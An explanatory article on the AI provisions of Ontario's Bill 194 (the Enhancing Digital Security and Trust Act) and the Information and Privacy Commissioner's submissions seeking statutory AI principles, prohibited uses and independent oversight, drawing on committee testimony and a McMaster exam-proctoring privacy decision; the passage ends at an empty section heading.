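# The Ontario Privacy Commissioner's Submissions on the AI Provisions of Bill 194

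## What did Bill 194 say about AI, and who is the Commissioner who responded to it?

Bill 194, the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, is an Ontario statute on how the province's public bodies handle digital technology. The Legislative Assembly passed it in November 2024. The first of its two schedules created a separate law, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA), which is Ontario's first statute on the use of artificial intelligence by public bodies such as ministries, hospitals, cities and school boards. While the bill was before the Assembly, the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, asked members to write binding AI principles, a list of prohibited uses and independent oversight into the Act. The AI sections do little on their own. The government preferred to settle the substance later, in regulations, and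 most of the disagreement is about that choice.

### The Commissioner

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC, which also refers to the office) is an officer of the Legislature. The Assembly appoints the Commissioner, who reports to it and, according to the IPC's *Role and Mandate*, is independent of the government of the day. The office, which dates from 1987, oversees the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), which covers provincial institutions, and its municipal counterpart (MFIPPA), along with the privacy rules for health records and for child and family services. Its staff resolve appeals over access to government records and investigate privacy complaints. They also advise on proposed legislation, though members of the Assembly can adopt or ignore the Commissioner's proposals.

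Kosseim took office on 1 July 2020. A panel of one Progressive Conservative, one New Democrat and one Green had unanimously recommended her, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Ontario announces appointment of Information and Privacy Commissioner* (2020). She had spent more than a decade as a senior lawyer and director general in the federal privacy commissioner's office, then moved to the law firm Osler. In 2025 she was moving into a second term, as Duball reported in *Kosseim reflects on state of play ahead of second Ontario IPC term*.

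### Six months from introduction to law

Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible for public and business service delivery, introduced the bill on 13 May 2024. Second reading debate opened on 28 May and did not resume until 22 October, after the summer recess, according to the legislative history on myparliament.ca's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024). Kosseim filed her written submission on 24 June, for a committee that had not yet started work on the bill.

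On 29 October the House limited further debate on Bill 194 and sent it to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy, which held public hearings on 14 and 15 November. Kosseim testified on the first morning, shortly after the minister. Members then had until 5 p.m. on 19 November, two working days after the hearings closed, to file amendments. Clause-by-clause consideration, when a committee proposes and votes on changes to each section, took place on 21 November. The bill received third reading and royal assent on 25 November, eleven days after the hearings began.

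Bill 194 covered several subjects, including AI. The explanatory note to the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024) describes powers to set rules on cyber security for public bodies and on children's data for school boards and children's aid societies. It also describes amendments to FIPPA that require privacy assessments and breach notices and let the Commissioner review institutions' information practices.

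### Statute, regulation and "prescribed"

A statute is a law that the Legislature debates and votes on. A regulation is a binding rule that cabinet or a single minister makes under a power in a statute, without a vote of the Legislature. (Ontario statutes call cabinet the "Lieutenant Governor in Council" when it acts in this role.) In a statute, "prescribed" means specified in a regulation, so a duty on "such public sector entities as may be prescribed" applies to no one until a regulation specifies which entities it covers.

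Legislatures routinely leave forms, deadlines and technical detail to regulation, because amending a statute is slow. Bill 194 drew criticism for how much of its content it left to regulation. At the first hearing, which the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP054* (2024) transcribes, the NDP member Chris Glover counted 52 uses of "regulation" in the bill and one of "transparency". McCarthy replied that AI and cyber attacks evolve so fast that the government has to be "nimble and agile". A word count is a crude measure, and Glover's covered the whole bill. But McCarthy also described the AI part in modest terms, saying it would define AI systems and prepare for "potential future regulation" of certain public bodies.

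### The AI sections, one by one

The sections of EDSTA that matter for AI are section 1, which contains the definitions, and sections 5 to 8. The wording here comes from the law in force, the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024). The law firm Blakes described the same duties when the bill appeared in May 2024.

Section 1 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, decision, recommendation or piece of text, that can affect the physical or virtual world. Cabinet can add other kinds of system by regulation. The word "infers" probably excludes a fixed points formula that staff wrote by hand, even if a computer adds up the points. "Use" covers systems that a public body builds or buys, systems that a contractor develops for it, and publicly available systems, so an employee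 who drafts letters with a free chatbot at work arguably brings the employer within the definition.

Under the same section, the Act can apply only to a "public sector entity", which means any institution under FIPPA or MFIPPA, a children's aid society or a school board. A government amendment in committee excluded the Legislative Assembly.

Section 5 contains most of the duties. It applies to prescribed entities that "use or intend to use" AI in prescribed circumstances, so it can cover a project that is still being planned. These entities must inform the public about their use of the system and develop and implement an accountability framework, both "in accordance with the regulations". They must also take any steps the regulations prescribe to manage risk and follow any other prescribed requirements. They must not use an AI system where the regulations prohibit the use, but the Act itself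 lists no prohibited uses.

Cabinet must prescribe entities and circumstances separately for section 6, and the section's duties begin only when an entity is using the system. The entity must then disclose information about the use and ensure that an individual oversees it and provides additional information. This is the Act's human oversight rule, but it does not specify whether the person overseeing the system needs any expertise, looks at individual cases or can overrule a result. Regulations would have to settle these questions.

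Section 7, the longest of the group, consists entirely of cabinet's powers to make regulations. Cabinet may choose the entities and circumstances to which the rules apply. It may decide what information an entity must publish and when, what an accountability framework must contain and who is responsible under it, and what records the entity must keep. It may restrict a system to specified purposes or prohibit its use. It may also loosen the rules by listing information that entities need not provide, or by exempting them from providing any in specified circumstances. The section uses "may" throughout, so cabinet is not obliged to make any regulations, and it has no deadline for making them.

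Section 8 gives the minister a narrower power to make regulations that set technical standards for the use of AI by entities the minister prescribes. Elsewhere in the Act, the minister can issue binding directives, which are quicker to make than regulations, on cyber security and on digital technology for children. The AI sections do not provide for directives, so only regulations can give EDSTA's AI rules any content.

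### An invented example: ranking applicants for housing support

Suppose a city buys software that ranks applicants for housing support, using past files to predict which households are in the greatest need. Staff then work down the list. The city and the software are made up, but the legal steps are those of the Act.

The bill's definitions cover this case. A municipality is an MFIPPA institution and therefore a public sector entity. The software counts as an AI system because it infers a ranking from its input, and a city that buys it from a vendor is still using it. But each duty applies only if regulations extend it to the city and the situation and specify what it requires.

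| Duty on the city | Regulation that brings the city in | Regulation that gives the duty its content |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the public about the software, s. 5(2) | Cabinet names the city, and circumstances such as deciding who gets social benefits, for section 5 | What to publish, how and when |
| Keep an accountability framework, s. 5(3) | As above | Form, contents, roles and records |
| Manage risks, s. 5(4) | As above | The steps to take |
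| Meet other requirements, s. 5(5) | As above | The requirements, for example a limit on purposes |
| Avoid prohibited uses, s. 5(6) | As above | A prohibition that covers this kind of ranking |
| Disclose information about the use, s. 6(2)(a) | Cabinet names the city and the circumstances for section 6 | What to disclose, how and when |
| Have a person oversee the ranking and provide further information, s. 6(2)(b) | As above | How that person exercises oversight, and what information to provide |
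| Conform to technical standards, s. 8 | The minister names the city | The standards |

If cabinet specified the city and the circumstances for section 5 but made no other regulations, the duties on risk, requirements and prohibited uses would be empty, because their content comes entirely from the regulations. It is less clear whether the duties to inform the public and to keep an accountability framework would also be empty. A court might find that the city owed the public some information, but the city would have no way of knowing how much.

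The applicants still have some protection in the meantime, because MFIPPA governs how the city collects, uses and discloses their personal information, and the IPC oversees that law. But a family near the bottom of the list could not rely on EDSTA to learn that software had ranked it, or to insist that a person look at the result. Roughly the same is true today. The AI sections have been in force since 29 January 2025, but the regulations on the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page, which took effect on 1 July 2026, cover cyber security and school boards' handling of children's data, not AI.

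### What the Commissioner had already asked for

Kosseim's office had called for binding rules on AI a year before the bill. On 25 May 2023, her office and the Ontario Human Rights Commission issued a joint statement on AI in the public sector (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, 2023). The government already had a Trustworthy AI Framework from 2021, with draft principles and guidelines. The two bodies commended it as a foundation but said that Ontario urgently needed "a binding set of robust and granular rules".

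Their reasons were partly about privacy and partly about discrimination. AI systems often depend on very large amounts of personal information, which may have been collected unlawfully and which public bodies may not protect properly. Even a system trained on de-identified data can perpetuate bias against groups that human rights law protects. People may also struggle to understand or challenge a decision that rests on an opaque inference, and generative systems can produce flawed or inaccurate content. In the statement, they added that all these risks grow when nobody evaluates a system properly before and after adopting it.

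Neither the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, nor the federal Bill C-27 would have covered Ontario's public sector, so the province had to write its own rules.

The 2023 statement called for guardrails on safety, privacy, accountability, transparency and human rights. In 2024, after Bill 194 was introduced, Kosseim also proposed a list of prohibited uses and a body to enforce the rules, neither of which was in the 2023 statement.

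### How the submission is laid out

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) welcomes the bill's aims but objects that Schedule 1 contains none of the guardrails from the year before. Throughout the submission, Kosseim wanted principles for high-risk technologies set out in law, more openness in how the government makes rules under that law, and accountability to an overseer independent of government, with recourse for people who believe a public body has violated their rights.

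The first six recommendations concern Schedule 1 as a whole:

1. Add a purpose clause, an operative section that states the Act's aims and guides how people interpret the rest.
2. Acknowledge in the Act the IPC's existing powers over the bodies it regulates.
3. Require public consultation before the government adopts regulations, on the model of Ontario's health privacy statute.
4. Require the minister to consult the IPC before proposing or adopting regulations, or issuing directives, that may affect access or privacy rights.
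5. Publish the minister's directives.
6. Protect whistleblowers, with a fine of up to $5,000 for anyone who retaliates against them.

Recommendation 5 does not directly affect AI, because the minister has no power to issue directives under the AI sections. Recommendations 7 to 9 deal with cyber security.

Recommendations 10 to 12 deal specifically with AI. Recommendation 10 would add six principles to the statute, requiring AI that public bodies use to be valid and reliable, safe, privacy-protective, transparent, accountable and human rights-affirming. Recommendation 11 would adopt a risk-based framework, with stricter oversight for systems more likely to cause serious harm. Recommendation 12 would add a statutory list of prohibited uses, or "no-go zones", which cabinet could extend by regulation. The remaining recommendations cover children's technology and FIPPA.

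By November, Kosseim had narrowed her AI recommendations to four priorities. Her written speaking notes for the committee, *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194*, close by urging members to "zero in on" a handful of recommendations, including 1, 2, 10 and 12 on AI. These leave out the risk-based framework and the two consultation requirements. According to the transcript, she did not read out the numbers in her opening statement, but she began with independent oversight and went on to principles and prohibitions.

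## Why did the Commissioner want AI principles and prohibitions in the Act itself?

Kosseim argued that public bodies that use AI can seriously damage people's rights, and that Bill 194 left the rules that would prevent this damage to cabinet and the minister. In her view, some of those rules express values, which do not change with the technology, so the Legislature should set them in the statute and leave technical detail to regulation.

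The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario accepted much of the government's position. In her written submission, she called the government's reliance on regulation "understandable in a rapidly changing environment". She disagreed with the government about how much the Act itself had to contain before cabinet started making rules under it.

### What had gone wrong elsewhere

The evidence for the first step came mostly from other countries. Kosseim's submission cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe, and the Dutch child benefits scandal, over which the government resigned in 2021. Patricia DeGuire, chief commissioner of the Ontario Human Rights Commission, told the committee on 14 November that the Dutch tax authority had used an algorithmic system to wrongly investigate 20,000 families (Legislative Assembly of Ontario,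 2024). Her colleague Alfred Fung described a British system for allocating donor livers that in effect shut out patients under 45. The administrators had not noticed the problem, and a patient on the waiting list could find it only because information about the scoring was available.

Robodebt is an awkward example for this bill because AI principles might not have covered it unless cabinet had extended the definition of AI. Bill 194 defines AI as a system that infers its output, whereas Robodebt spread people's annual income evenly across fortnights and raised debts based on the result.

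Another objection is that Ontario law already forbids discrimination. Brian Saunderson, a Progressive Conservative member, put it to DeGuire that the Human Rights Code overrides other provincial statutes whether or not Bill 194 mentions it. DeGuire replied that legislators should not leave people to assume the protection is there. Susie Lindsay, counsel at the Law Commission of Ontario, an independent legal research body, gave a more concrete answer the next day. She said that governments in Australia, Denmark and the Netherlands had deployed discriminatory systems despite having human rights frameworks similar to Ontario's (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024, transcript of 15 November). She added that such laws work in hindsight, because someone brings a claim only after something has gone wrong. This is little help to a person who does not know that software played a part in the decision.

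### A purpose clause, and what a court could do with it

Recommendation 1 would open the Act with a purpose clause, which Kosseim's office drafted in full. Under the draft, public bodies would limit their handling of personal information to what is necessary and proportionate, and would be transparent as far as security allows. Their AI would have to be valid, reliable and safe, and to protect privacy and human rights. The clause also covers children's technology and calls for compliance to be reviewed independently of government.

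The bill had a preamble that mentions privacy, transparency and independent oversight. Kosseim objected that a preamble does not have the force of law. It creates no rights for individuals and no duties for public bodies, and courts may interpret it inconsistently. Lindsay thought somewhat better of preambles and described this one as an interpretive guide. These positions are compatible because a court can consult a preamble and still give more weight to a section of the Act. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had also proposed a purpose clause, but only for the AI part. Her clause would commit public bodies to AI that is transparent and accountable and respects privacy and human rights.

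A purpose clause matters most when someone challenges a regulation in court. On 8 November 2024, six days before Kosseim testified, the Supreme Court of Canada (2024) ruled on such a challenge in *Auer v. Auer*. A divorced father argued that the federal cabinet had exceeded its powers under the Divorce Act by making child support guidelines that required him to pay a greater share of the costs than the mother.

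An earlier case, *Katz Group*, had made that kind of argument very hard to win, because a challenger who said that a regulation was inconsistent with the purpose of its Act had to show that it was "irrelevant, extraneous, or completely unrelated" to that purpose. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2024) explains that the judges unanimously dropped this threshold. Courts now ask whether a regulation falls reasonably within the power the statute grants. York University's *Auer v Auer* (2024) notes that other parts of *Katz Group* survive, including the principle that a regulation should be consistent with both the specific provisions of its Act and the Act's overriding purpose.

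This makes recommendation 1 more valuable than it was when Kosseim filed it in June. Suppose cabinet exempted cities from disclosing anything about software that ranks people for housing. If her clause were in the Act, an applicant could argue that the exemption was unreasonable given the Act's stated purpose of transparency. Otherwise, a court would have to infer the purpose from the preamble and the other sections, several of which expressly allow exemptions.

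The same case shows the limits of the approach. The Divorce Act gave cabinet very broad authority, but required it to base the guidelines on the principle that spouses share the obligation to maintain their children according to their means. Kosseim wanted roughly this kind of statutory principle. The court found that the guidelines respected it, and the father lost. A principle in the statute narrows cabinet's choices but still leaves many. A purpose clause also has little effect where cabinet has made no regulation, because there is nothing to test against it.

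### The six principles

Recommendation 10 goes further than the purpose clause. It would put six principles into the Act as rules for public bodies, with the details to follow in regulations or technical standards. Kosseim derived them from the 2023 joint statement, and she pointed to similar lists from the OECD, the G7 and Ontario's own government. The submission explains what each would involve:

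| Principle | What a public body would have to do |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Use only technology that has met independent testing standards and works as intended in the setting where staff will use it, then keep testing it |
| Safe | Monitor the system throughout its life, and check that it supports health, economic security and the environment and can withstand accidents and deliberate interference |
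| Privacy-protective | Have clear legal authority for the personal data it uses, including training data; protect inferences about people as personal information; tell people about the use and, where appropriate, let them choose a human decision-maker |
| Transparent | Keep enough technical information to account for each decision; tell people when AI has made a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI and when AI has generated what they are reading |
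| Accountable | Assign responsibilities, assess the risks of algorithms, document design choices and important decisions, let people challenge results, and answer to an independent body that can order corrections |
| Human rights-affirming | Design systems to be fair and to redress historical discrimination, since applying the same logic to everyone can perpetuate it |

Kosseim put validity first because she wanted all the other statutory obligations to depend on testing, both before a public body adopts a system and while it is in use. A city that bought housing software, for example, would need evidence that it worked for the city's own applicants, and a vendor's results from elsewhere might not be enough.

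The privacy principle would also require public bodies to protect inferences as personal information. A prediction that a family is at low risk of homelessness may not appear in any form the family filled in, but it could determine their place on the list. Under Kosseim's proposal, the city would have to protect that prediction as carefully as the family's address or income.

Some of the other demands are much vaguer. For example, it is unclear how a hospital would show that its scheduling software supports the environment. The submission also gives no draft wording for recommendation 10, and its explanations use both "must" and "should", so it is unclear whether the principles would be duties or aims. Duties would bind public bodies as soon as the Act came into force, whether or not cabinet made regulations, while aims would mostly guide interpretation, as the purpose clause does.

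At the hearing, André Côté of The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, supported including the principles. But he said that AI policy-making tends to focus on principles at the expense of specific, enforceable provisions, and he wanted "principles-plus". Kosseim proposed to address this problem with stricter rules for risky systems and outright bans.

### Stricter rules and outright bans

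Recommendation 11 would add a risk-based framework to the Act. Public bodies would assess how likely a system is to cause harm and how serious the harm could be, and riskier systems would face stricter oversight. The submission cites the European Union's AI Act and a Colorado statute, among others, as models.

Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of technology, told the committee that a system is high-risk when it can significantly affect someone's life and the effect is hard to reverse without causing undue harm. His examples were profiling people for bail, child welfare, and the allocation of benefits, where people who lose support may never recover. Public bodies could deploy a system more quickly if its consequences were minor and easy to undo. Software that ranks applicants for housing would probably count as high-risk by this definition.

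Recommendation 11 would have required Cabinet to create such a scheme. Cabinet could create one without the recommendation, because it chooses which entities and circumstances each duty applies to.

Recommendation 12 deals with uses that Kosseim considered unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Bill 194 let cabinet prohibit uses by regulation, but she wanted the Act to contain a list from the start. She took four examples from Article 5 of the EU AI Act and repeated them when Chris Glover, the NDP member, asked what she would ban:

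- systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, physical or psychological harm;
- systems that give people social scores based on their behaviour or personality, where the scores can lead to harmful or unfair treatment;
- systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or from security cameras;
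- systems that assess how likely a person is to commit a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing personality traits.

Each ban is narrower than it may appear. Because the last one includes the word "solely", it would still allow crime prediction that also relies on other evidence. Bail profiling and benefits software are not on the list. Glover later told other witnesses that the IPC wanted to prohibit both, but Parsons had given them as examples of high-risk uses.

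The ban on scraping would apply to a tool that police services in Ontario had already used. Clearview AI is a facial recognition service that compares suspects with images collected from across the internet. Côté told the committee that police used it without internal controls and in violation of privacy law. The episode can be used to argue for or against a ban, since it shows both that public bodies in the province will adopt such a tool if nobody stops them and that existing privacy law already gave the authorities grounds to object. A statutory ban would have removed any doubt about legality beforehand.

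Kosseim asked the government to consider "a similar list", so she was not insisting on the European wording. As with the principles, she did not draft the clause. Under her proposal, Cabinet could add to the list by regulation, but only the Legislature could remove something from it. This restriction is the main drawback for a government that wants flexibility, and she defended it by arguing that views about these uses are very unlikely to change.

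### A say in the regulations

Kosseim expected regulations to contain much of the detail even if the committee accepted everything she asked for, so she also wanted safeguards on how the government makes them. Recommendation 3, modelled on section 74 of Ontario's health privacy statute, would require the government to consult the public before adopting a regulation under the Act. The minister would have to consider the comments, particularly those of disadvantaged groups who are usually absent from rule-making.

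Under recommendation 4, the minister would have to consult the IPC before proposing or adopting regulations that may affect access or privacy rights. The concern is that a regulation on AI could easily cover the same records as FIPPA or MFIPPA but impose different requirements on public bodies. The bill provided that FIPPA or MFIPPA would prevail in a conflict, but Kosseim thought it better to prevent conflicts than to leave school boards or town clerks to find them.

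McCarthy, the minister, told the committee that the government would publish proposed regulations on Ontario's regulatory registry and that the IPC would be "very much involved" in developing them. If he meant it, enacting the two recommendations would have required little extra of the government. It would also have bound later ministers, which his promise at the hearing could not do.

Recommendation 5, on publishing the minister's directives, concerns cyber security and children's technology rather than AI. The bill exempted directives from the usual requirement to publish them in the *Ontario Gazette* and on the province's legislation website.

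### The minister's answer

Besides arguing that rules on AI have to be nimble, McCarthy told the committee on 14 November that the core principles were already in the bill. When Glover asked whether he would add the six principles, McCarthy replied that the bill built on the government's Trustworthy AI Framework and on input from the IPC and the Human Rights Commission. He listed the bill's principles as no AI in secret, transparency, accountability, human judgment, and the assessment and mitigation of risk.

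Each item on McCarthy's list corresponds to a duty in section 5 or 6, so he was right that the bill covered those topics. But the duties depend on rules that the bill left to regulations, so a city that no regulation mentions can use AI in secret without breaching either section.

His list was also shorter than Kosseim's. Sections 5 and 6 don't mention human rights or require AI systems to work. Privacy appears in the preamble, which Kosseim considered too weak. When Glover asked again about a statement on human rights, McCarthy said the bill "speaks for itself".

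The argument that AI changes too quickly for the principles to be set in the Act is better, and Kosseim partly agreed with it. When Glover asked her why the principles belonged in the legislation, she said that standards need room to evolve, and regulations are useful for that, but everyone involved also needs to know the limits within which they will evolve. Aris Babikian, a government member, later suggested that nobody can foresee how AI will develop. She answered that she could not imagine a day when Ontarians would not want AI to be transparent, accountable and safe.

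This is persuasive for the principles. None of the six depends on a particular technology, so it seems unlikely that a development in AI would force the Legislature to repeal one. McCarthy's point is stronger against the prohibitions, which describe specific techniques and could become outdated or ban something harmless.

Kosseim also argued that regulations need a "legislative footing" and cannot stand if the core provisions are missing from the statute. That is true in general, but the argument seems weaker than her others because section 7 already gives cabinet explicit power to restrict or prohibit uses of AI and to set requirements for the bodies that use it. The bill did lack any direction on how to use that power.

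### Where the other witnesses stood

Glover asked most of the panels about the six principles, and hardly anyone objected. Technation, a technology industry association, agreed to them, as did the Vector Institute, an AI research body. The Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents technology companies, said certainty about the government's direction helps its members innovate. IBM Canada wanted first to compare the proposal with rules in other countries. This support counts for something, but agreeing that AI should be safe and reliable commits a witness to very little.

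Kosseim also said that the Ontario Bar Association and Scassa wanted guardrails in the statute. The Law Commission of Ontario came closest to her position, asking for principles, risk categories and prohibitions in the Act. Its executive director, Nye Thomas, noted that the AI sections were about a page and a half long. He said the bill "isn't quite at the starting line yet", though he did not want anything like the EU's 140 pages. The Law Commission was also more specific than Kosseim about risk, and opposed simply dividing systems into high-impact ones and the rest.

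CIFAR, a research institute that runs Canada's national AI strategy, had priorities closer to the government's. Its representative, Nabilah Chowdhury, asked for speed, flexibility and little bureaucracy. But she too favoured "principles-based legislation", because she thought it would need fewer amendments as AI changed. She was using the government's argument for flexibility to support something like recommendation 10.

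The clearest disagreement was over prohibitions. Prateek Sureka of Technation opposed putting them in the Act for now, preferring to leave them to regulation as the technology develops. Charles Finlay, who runs a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, resisted risk categories for similar reasons and thought existing rights legislation was a sufficient safeguard. But he was speaking mainly about cyber security, and when Glover asked about the AI principles, he answered "potentially, yes".

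### The federal warning

Kosseim told the government that it was repeating a federal mistake, and she called the federal experience a "cautionary tale". Ottawa's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, had also left the main obligations to regulations. It attracted heavy criticism, and the federal government changed its approach.

Côté told the committee how the federal bill had been repaired. The bill imposed duties on "high-impact" systems, and critics asked which systems those were. The minister eventually produced a list, but too late to consult people about it properly. Côté was still content for Ontario to pass a framework first and work out the details later, rather than put everything in the statute, provided that the consultation took place.

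Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, six weeks after Bill 194 received royal assent, when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's advice. Because prorogation ended the bill, its failure is not direct evidence against leaving rules to regulation. But the criticism Kosseim had in mind did force Ottawa to rewrite it. Ontario's government had a majority and passed Bill 194 in six months, so it faced much less pressure to rewrite its bill.

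## What independent oversight did the Commissioner ask for, and why did the government refuse?

Kosseim also objected that nobody independent of the government would check whether public bodies followed the AI rules, whoever wrote them. She proposed adding a clause to the Act that would restate her office's existing powers. At the hearing she described a broader role, in which her office would oversee AI's effects on privacy. The committee rejected the clause on 21 November 2024. Government members argued that oversight belonged to elected politicians, that further powers would make government less flexible, and that the Commissioner already had the powers she needed. The last argument was partly right, because the clause would have restated existing powers and so changed less than either side seemed to think.

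### What happens when a public body breaks the rules

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario called Schedule 1 a "self-governing model". The government would both write the rules and oversee compliance with them. The bill had no enforcement provision and no consequence for a breach.

The text of the Act supports this. Sections 5 and 6 impose duties on public bodies, but the Act creates no offence, inspection power or complaint procedure. Three general sections also limit the consequences of a breach.

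Under section 12, the Act does not create a "private law duty of care", which someone must show to sue for negligence. Suppose a regulation required the city in the earlier housing example to test its software, but the city ignored the regulation and a family lost its place on the list because of an error. The family could not sue on the basis that the Act made the city responsible for protecting them, but they could still rely on any duty the city owed them under ordinary negligence law.

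Section 13 probably matters more. Failure to comply with the Act, or with a regulation or directive under it, does not affect the validity of any decision, policy or regulation. If the city used software that a regulation prohibited, its decisions about who got housing support would stand unless the family successfully challenged them on another ground, such as discrimination or unfair procedure. Without this section, one missed notice could cast doubt on thousands of decisions, including those that went in people's favour, but the section also takes away the remedy an applicant would most want.

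If EDSTA conflicts with FIPPA, MFIPPA or any other Act or regulation, section 14 gives priority to the other law. EDSTA therefore ranks below any regulation that cabinet makes under another statute.

If the Legislature had adopted Kosseim's six principles, sections 13 and 14 would have weakened them too. Section 13 covers breaches of the Act itself, so a decision based on unreliable software would have violated the Act but remained valid. A court could perhaps still have declared that the city broke the law, or ordered it to comply in future. Section 13 might also have kept a regulation valid if the minister made it without the consultation Kosseim wanted. It would be less likely to protect a regulation that contradicted the Act's purpose, because a court would probably find that cabinet had exceeded its powers rather than failed to comply with the Act.

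None of Kosseim's six general recommendations would have amended these sections, so even if the Act had included the principles, people would have depended heavily on someone with the power to enforce them.

### What recommendation 2 would have added

For the public bodies that EDSTA covers, recommendation 2 would give the Commissioner "all the powers, duties, and functions currently established" by FIPPA, MFIPPA, Ontario's health privacy and child and family services statutes, and other legislation.

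The Commissioner already had all of these powers. Nothing in Schedule 1 removed them, and section 14 protected the statutes behind them. The clause would mainly have stopped public bodies from arguing that EDSTA had replaced the IPC's authority over their AI systems, and shown readers of the Act that the Commissioner had a role. That has some value when two sets of rules apply to the same records.

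But the clause would not have let the IPC enforce EDSTA. If a regulation required the city to publish a description of its housing software and the city refused, the Commissioner could have investigated how the city handled applicants' personal information, but not the refusal. She also would have had no power over harms that don't involve personal information. For example, a ministry's chatbot might give people wrong advice about benefits without recording who they are, or a city that uses neighbourhood statistics to decide which roads to repair might neglect the poorer districts.

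In her testimony, Kosseim asked for an independent oversight role "as it relates to the significant privacy implications of AI". When Brian Riddell, a government member, asked for her top three recommendations, she grouped recommendations 1 and 2 as a way to give her office a role over Schedule 1. But the purpose clause in recommendation 1 calls for independent review without saying who would do it, and recommendation 2 does not give the IPC any power to review compliance with EDSTA. A court would have had to interpret both generously to find the role she described. Her accountability principle, for which she offered no draft wording, went further by including a body that could order corrections.

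Her comparison with other jurisdictions has a similar problem. Kosseim cited Quebec's Law 25, Alberta's Bill 33, the federal Bill C-27 and a 2021 Ontario white paper. According to her, all four envisage explicit obligations to protect personal information in automated decision-making, overseen by an independent privacy commissioner. Only Quebec's was already law. More importantly, Recommendation 2 contains no new obligations, so on its own it would not have brought Ontario level with the measures she described. Those measures are also not precedents for having a privacy commissioner oversee AI that uses no personal information.

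### What the IPC could already do: exam software at McMaster

Less than three months before the government introduced Bill 194, Kosseim ruled on a public body's use of AI in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC)'s *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024). The case began in January 2021, when a student complained about software that McMaster University used to supervise online exams. The student did not want the university to know who had complained, so the IPC closed the student's file and opened another on its own initiative.

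The program, Respondus Monitor, recorded students through their webcams. Its AI analysed their facial expressions, posture, gaze and speech, and flagged behaviour that might indicate cheating. Instructors received a report of the flags and could request the recording if they had concerns.

Kosseim found that McMaster could lawfully collect this information because it was necessary for supervising exams. But McMaster had not given students adequate notice, and its contract with the vendor did not protect the recordings well enough. The vendor was also using recordings to improve its product without students' consent. She recommended that McMaster get the vendor's written commitment to stop, and suspend the software if the vendor did not promptly agree. This was a realistic demand, since the vendor had said publicly that it did not use data from the European Union or California in this way.

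All of this came under ordinary privacy law. Kosseim then noted that Ontario had no law or binding policy specifically on public sector AI. She still recommended that McMaster add safeguards by assessing the algorithm's likely impact, consulting students, letting any student choose an in-person exam, and offering an informal way to contest a flag. The university committed to using a federal tool for impact assessments.

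The decision also shows the limits of her authority. She cited research suggesting that such software flags people with darker skin more often, but wrote that findings under human rights law were outside her mandate. As a private company, the vendor was outside her jurisdiction. She made recommendations rather than orders, and asked McMaster to report back within six months. By then, three years had passed since the complaint, and in-person exams were possible again.

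So privacy law covered much of the problem, but only because the software depended on recordings of identifiable students. The IPC has since dealt with other cases. *Bridging the Gap Ethical AI Oversight* lists a 2025 decision on facial-recognition vending machines at the University of Waterloo and another on AI scribes, which write up medical appointments.

### New powers over provincial bodies, but not cities

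Schedule 2 of Bill 194 expanded the Commissioner's powers under FIPPA from 1 July 2025 (Saban, Hart and Chernos, 2025, *Recent Amendments to FIPPA*). The Government of Ontario's text of the bill adds section 49.0.1, which lets her review how an institution handles personal information and require it to produce records. If she finds a breach of FIPPA's privacy rules, she can order the institution to stop or change the practice, or to destroy the information. She can also ask to see the privacy assessments that Schedule 2 requires.

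If the McMaster case arose today, Kosseim could order the university to stop letting its vendor use the recordings to improve its products. The additional AI safeguards would probably still be recommendations, because she can only order what FIPPA requires.

The right to complain is narrower, covering only people whom an institution has notified of a privacy breach. Kosseim told the committee that the clause was among the narrowest she had seen. Someone who suspects that an AI system used inaccurate information about them has no such right. The Commissioner can also start a review if she has "other reason to believe" that an institution is breaking the rules, so a letter from that person might still prompt one. After the bill passed, Kosseim wrote that it gave people "no clear or direct avenue" for such complaints (reported in Singh, 2024, *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has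 significant shortcomings*). Her wording seems fair, since it allows for this indirect route.

Schedule 2 did not amend MFIPPA, so the new powers did not cover municipalities. A city that used software to rank people for housing support would not have faced the new reviews and orders that applied to a ministry using the same software. The IPC still encouraged municipal bodies to follow many of the new practices, according to Lexpert's *Ontario Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act changes*.

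The government has since decided to close this gap. The explanatory note to the Government of Ontario's *Plan to Protect Ontario Act (Budget Measures), 2026* (Bill 97) describes similar reviews under MFIPPA. The Commissioner will be able to make binding orders after these reviews, according to Lerners' *Amendments to MFIPPA and FIPPA Passed*. WeirFoulds' *Bill 97 Explained* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the main privacy provisions for municipal bodies take effect, more than two years after Bill 194 became law.

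### Whistleblowers

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a public body has tested its software or is using it for a prohibited purpose, but employees are more likely to know. Recommendation 6 would have let employees report a suspected breach of EDSTA in confidence, either to the Commissioner or to an officer designated by the minister. It would also have barred employers from dismissing, demoting or harassing them for doing so.

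Schedule 2 added a whistleblower section to FIPPA, but it covers only breaches of FIPPA. It requires the Commissioner to keep an informant's identity confidential but does not itself prohibit retaliation. Brendan Gray, the IPC's legal counsel, told the committee that this section needed more protections and that Schedule 1 needed its own whistleblower clause.

Recommendation 6 went further than recommendation 2 in one respect, because it would have given the IPC a new function under EDSTA. But if an employee reported untested software that used no personal information, the Commissioner would have had to protect the employee's identity without clear power to investigate the report.

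Kosseim's worry about conflicting rules extended to children's data, on which her office already issued orders and guidance.

### What the minister told the committee

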